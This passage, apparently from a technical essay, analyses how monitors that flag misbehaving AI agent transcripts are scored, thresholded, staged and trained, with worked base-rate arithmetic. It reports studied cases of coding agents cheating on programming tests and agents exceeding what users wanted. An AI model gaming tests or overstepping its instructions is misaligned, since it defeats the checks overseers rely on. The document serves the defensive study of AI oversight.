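StepGuard outputs a verdict without a graded score, so it sorts transcripts into only two groups, and the developer cannot pick out the most suspicious tenth of those it flags. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, 3.9% of the flagged transcripts are malicious, compared with 0.17% of the passed ones. If the developer wants to flag only transcripts that are more likely malicious than not, neither group qualifies, and the corrected monitor always answers "benign". If the developer sets the threshold for flagging between 0.17% and 3.9%, the correction changes nothing.

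A developer can try to recover a score from the probability that the model assigns to the words of its verdict. But when a model reasons first, its reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model writes it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of score on question-answering models. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 72% of the time on a set of factual questions but only 52% of the time on mathematics (chance would give 50%).

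Another option is to sample several verdicts on each transcript and count the flags. Eight verdicts give nine possible scores, from zero to eight. But the guards that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom changed their verdicts between repeated judgements, so most transcripts would score zero or eight. It may be simpler to ask the monitor for a graded score.

### Setting the threshold on benign traffic

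If the monitor gives a graded score, a developer can choose a cut-off without knowing the base rate or trusting the probabilities. They can run the monitor on transcripts known to be benign and pick the cut-off that flags an acceptable share of them. If misbehaviour is very rare, a random sample of ordinary traffic will work almost as well.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used this method to study coding agents that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Three Claude models read each transcript and scored it from 1 to 10, where 10 meant definite misbehaviour. The researchers set each monitor's threshold at a 2% false-alarm rate, using 187 honest transcripts for one set of tasks and 596 for the other.

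A monitor's hit rate can differ between groups of agents even when its false-alarm rate is fixed. On the first set of tasks, without seeing the agents' reasoning, the weakest monitor, Haiku 4.5, caught 86% of the cheating by one group but only 61% by another. The second group had previously learned a set of rules that included a ban on gaming tests. On the second set of tasks, the difference between the groups came mostly from which tasks they cheated on.

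The study also shows that this method needs a lot of benign data. At a 2% false-alarm rate, a monitor would flag fewer than four of 187 benign transcripts. If it flags three, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.6%. A ten-point scale also allows only nine cut-offs, and there may be none that gives a rate close to the target.

A 2% false-alarm rate may not be strict enough either. With a hit rate of 86%, precision would be about 30% at a base rate of 1%, but only 0.4% at a base rate of 0.01%. If a developer lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, they would expect only one false alarm in 10,000 benign transcripts, so they would need many more transcripts than that to estimate the rate reliably.

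With a stricter threshold, the monitor also misses more misbehaviour. The table below shows the trade-off for a monitor that separates the classes as well as StepGuard did in the main example. It assumes the monitor has a graded score and that the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width. As before, 100 of the 10,000 transcripts are malicious.

| False-alarm rate | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
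|---|---|---|---|
| 21.6% | 86 | 2,138 | 4% |
| 5% | 59 | 495 | 11% |
| 2% | 43 | 198 | 18% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 20 | 45% |

Moving the threshold can therefore make the number of flags manageable, but the monitor then misses more than half of the misbehaviour it caught before. To catch more without raising the number of flags, the monitor has to get better at separating misbehaviour from acceptable behaviour.

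### Checking flagged transcripts a second time

A second check can provide some of that separation. Anthropic built auto mode's guard this way, using a general-purpose model with written instructions. In the first stage, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a quick yes-or-no verdict. It is instructed to err towards blocking at this stage. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

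The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% on a test set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the miss rates are rough.

A balance-trained monitor could serve as the first of two stages, where over-flagging does less harm because a second model checks the flags. If the second stage kept the same shares of right and wrong flags as Anthropic's did, about 77 of the 86 catches and 101 of the 2,138 false alarms in the main example would remain, and precision would rise from 4% to 43%. The actual gain would depend on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

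The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent learns why and usually tries another approach, so a false alarm leads to one retry. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked calls. At StepGuard's rate of 21.6%, it would take only about 93, so a person would soon have to step in even though the agent can retry.

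### Rewarding probabilities instead of verdicts

A developer could also avoid bare verdicts by rewarding the monitor for stating an accurate probability of malice. The usual choice is a squared-error reward:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a malicious transcript and 0 for a benign one. The monitor's average reward is highest when it outputs the true probability given the evidence. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward of this form as a baseline, though for a model that outputs its uncertainty about its answers to questions.

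Damani and colleagues trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. They combined the squared error with an ordinary reward for correctness. With the squared error alone, the model could earn the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. A monitor that outputs only the probability of malice could not do this.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a modified version of GRPO. On questions similar to the training set, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% after training for correctness alone. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46. A gap of 0.21 would be a serious problem for a monitor of rare misbehaviour, which needs to distinguish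 a score of 95% from one of 99%.

A monitor rewarded for accurate probabilities can still score well without reading the transcripts. If 2% of transcripts are malicious and the monitor always outputs 2%, its average squared error is 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02², or 0.0196. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error, the monitor averages 0.9804 out of a possible 1. Always outputting 0% would average 0.98.

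An advantage of the new reward is that any real evidence increases what the monitor can earn. The earlier example detector catches 80% of malicious transcripts and flags 5% of benign ones. Under an accuracy-style reward it earned 0.947, less than the 0.98 for always answering "benign". If it instead reports the true chance of malice in each group, 24.6% for the transcripts it would have flagged and 0.4% for the rest, it earns about 0.984, slightly more than the best constant answer. Always giving the same answer therefore no longer maximises this detector's reward, but the difference is less than 0.004, so training could still settle there.

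GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also bring back the original shortcut. Suppose the monitor can't yet tell the classes apart, and its answers to each transcript are split between 1.5% and 2.5%. The higher answer earns 0.0196 more reward on a malicious transcript, and the lower answer earns 0.0004 more on a benign one. Without the division, the average answer stays at 2%, because the first difference is 49 times as large but benign transcripts are 49 times as common. The division makes the two differences equal, so the benign transcripts outweigh the malicious ones and push the average answer down.

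With the division, the better answer gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1 on both kinds of transcript, so the benign majority pushes the answers down towards 0%. This is consistent with the overconfidence that *Uncalibrated Reasoning* reports for models trained with the division.

Balanced data would help here too. At a base rate of 50%, always stating 50% earns 0.75, so the monitor can gain up to 0.25 by reading the transcripts, compared with 0.0196 at a base rate of 2%. The developer could then apply the correction by Saerens and colleagues to the monitor's probabilities. Damani and colleagues ran their experiments on question answering and mathematics, so it is unclear how well this would work on agent transcripts.

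### Natural data, explicit costs or later correction

Training at the natural base rate is the most direct way to avoid teaching the monitor a false one. It also exposes the monitor to the full variety of ordinary work, which should help it avoid false alarms. But at a base rate of 0.01%, a training set of 4,000 transcripts would contain an average of 0.4 malicious ones. Developers who train on sets of that size therefore have to add malicious examples and decide how many to add. The tests on StepGuard used only mild imbalances, such as 70% safe and 30% unsafe training examples.

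Explicit penalties for misses and false alarms suit a monitor that gives only a verdict. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate in use is 1%. On balanced training data, each benign transcript should then have 99 ÷ 20, or about 5, times the weight of a malicious one. Under standard GRPO, these weights have to multiply the advantages, not the rewards.

These costs can change which monitor is best. The fixed weights in the StepGuard ablation seemed to overcorrect, since the guard caught only 77.5% of unsafe cases. But it also had fewer false alarms, at 14.6%. The table applies the 20-to-1 costs to the same 10,000 transcripts, counting each false alarm as 1:

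| Monitor | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance-GRPO | 13.6 | 2,138 | 2,410 |
| Fixed weights | 22.5 | 1,445 | 1,895 |
| Always-benign | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |

The supposedly overcorrected guard performs best, while Balance-GRPO does worse than having no monitor at all. Balance-GRPO beats the other guard only if a miss is at least 78 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be realistic for a leaked password or a deleted database, but probably not for a minor rule violation.

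Weighting the two classes unequally can bring back the incentive to collapse. If benign transcripts are weighted five to one, a monitor that always answers "benign" earns more reward than one whose hit rate is four times its false-alarm rate. It may be safer to train with equal weights first and introduce the unequal weights once the monitor can separate the classes. The developer also has to retrain the monitor whenever the weights or the base rate change.

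Balanced training with a later correction avoids that retraining, because the developer only has to move a threshold. It also provides plenty of malicious examples during training, so it looks like the best option for a monitor that can give a finely graded score. So far, the studies of agent monitors that support it have each tested only part of the approach. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on balanced data but had it give verdicts rather than graded scores. Khursheed and colleagues set thresholds on benign transcripts, but for general-purpose models that weren't specially trained as monitors.
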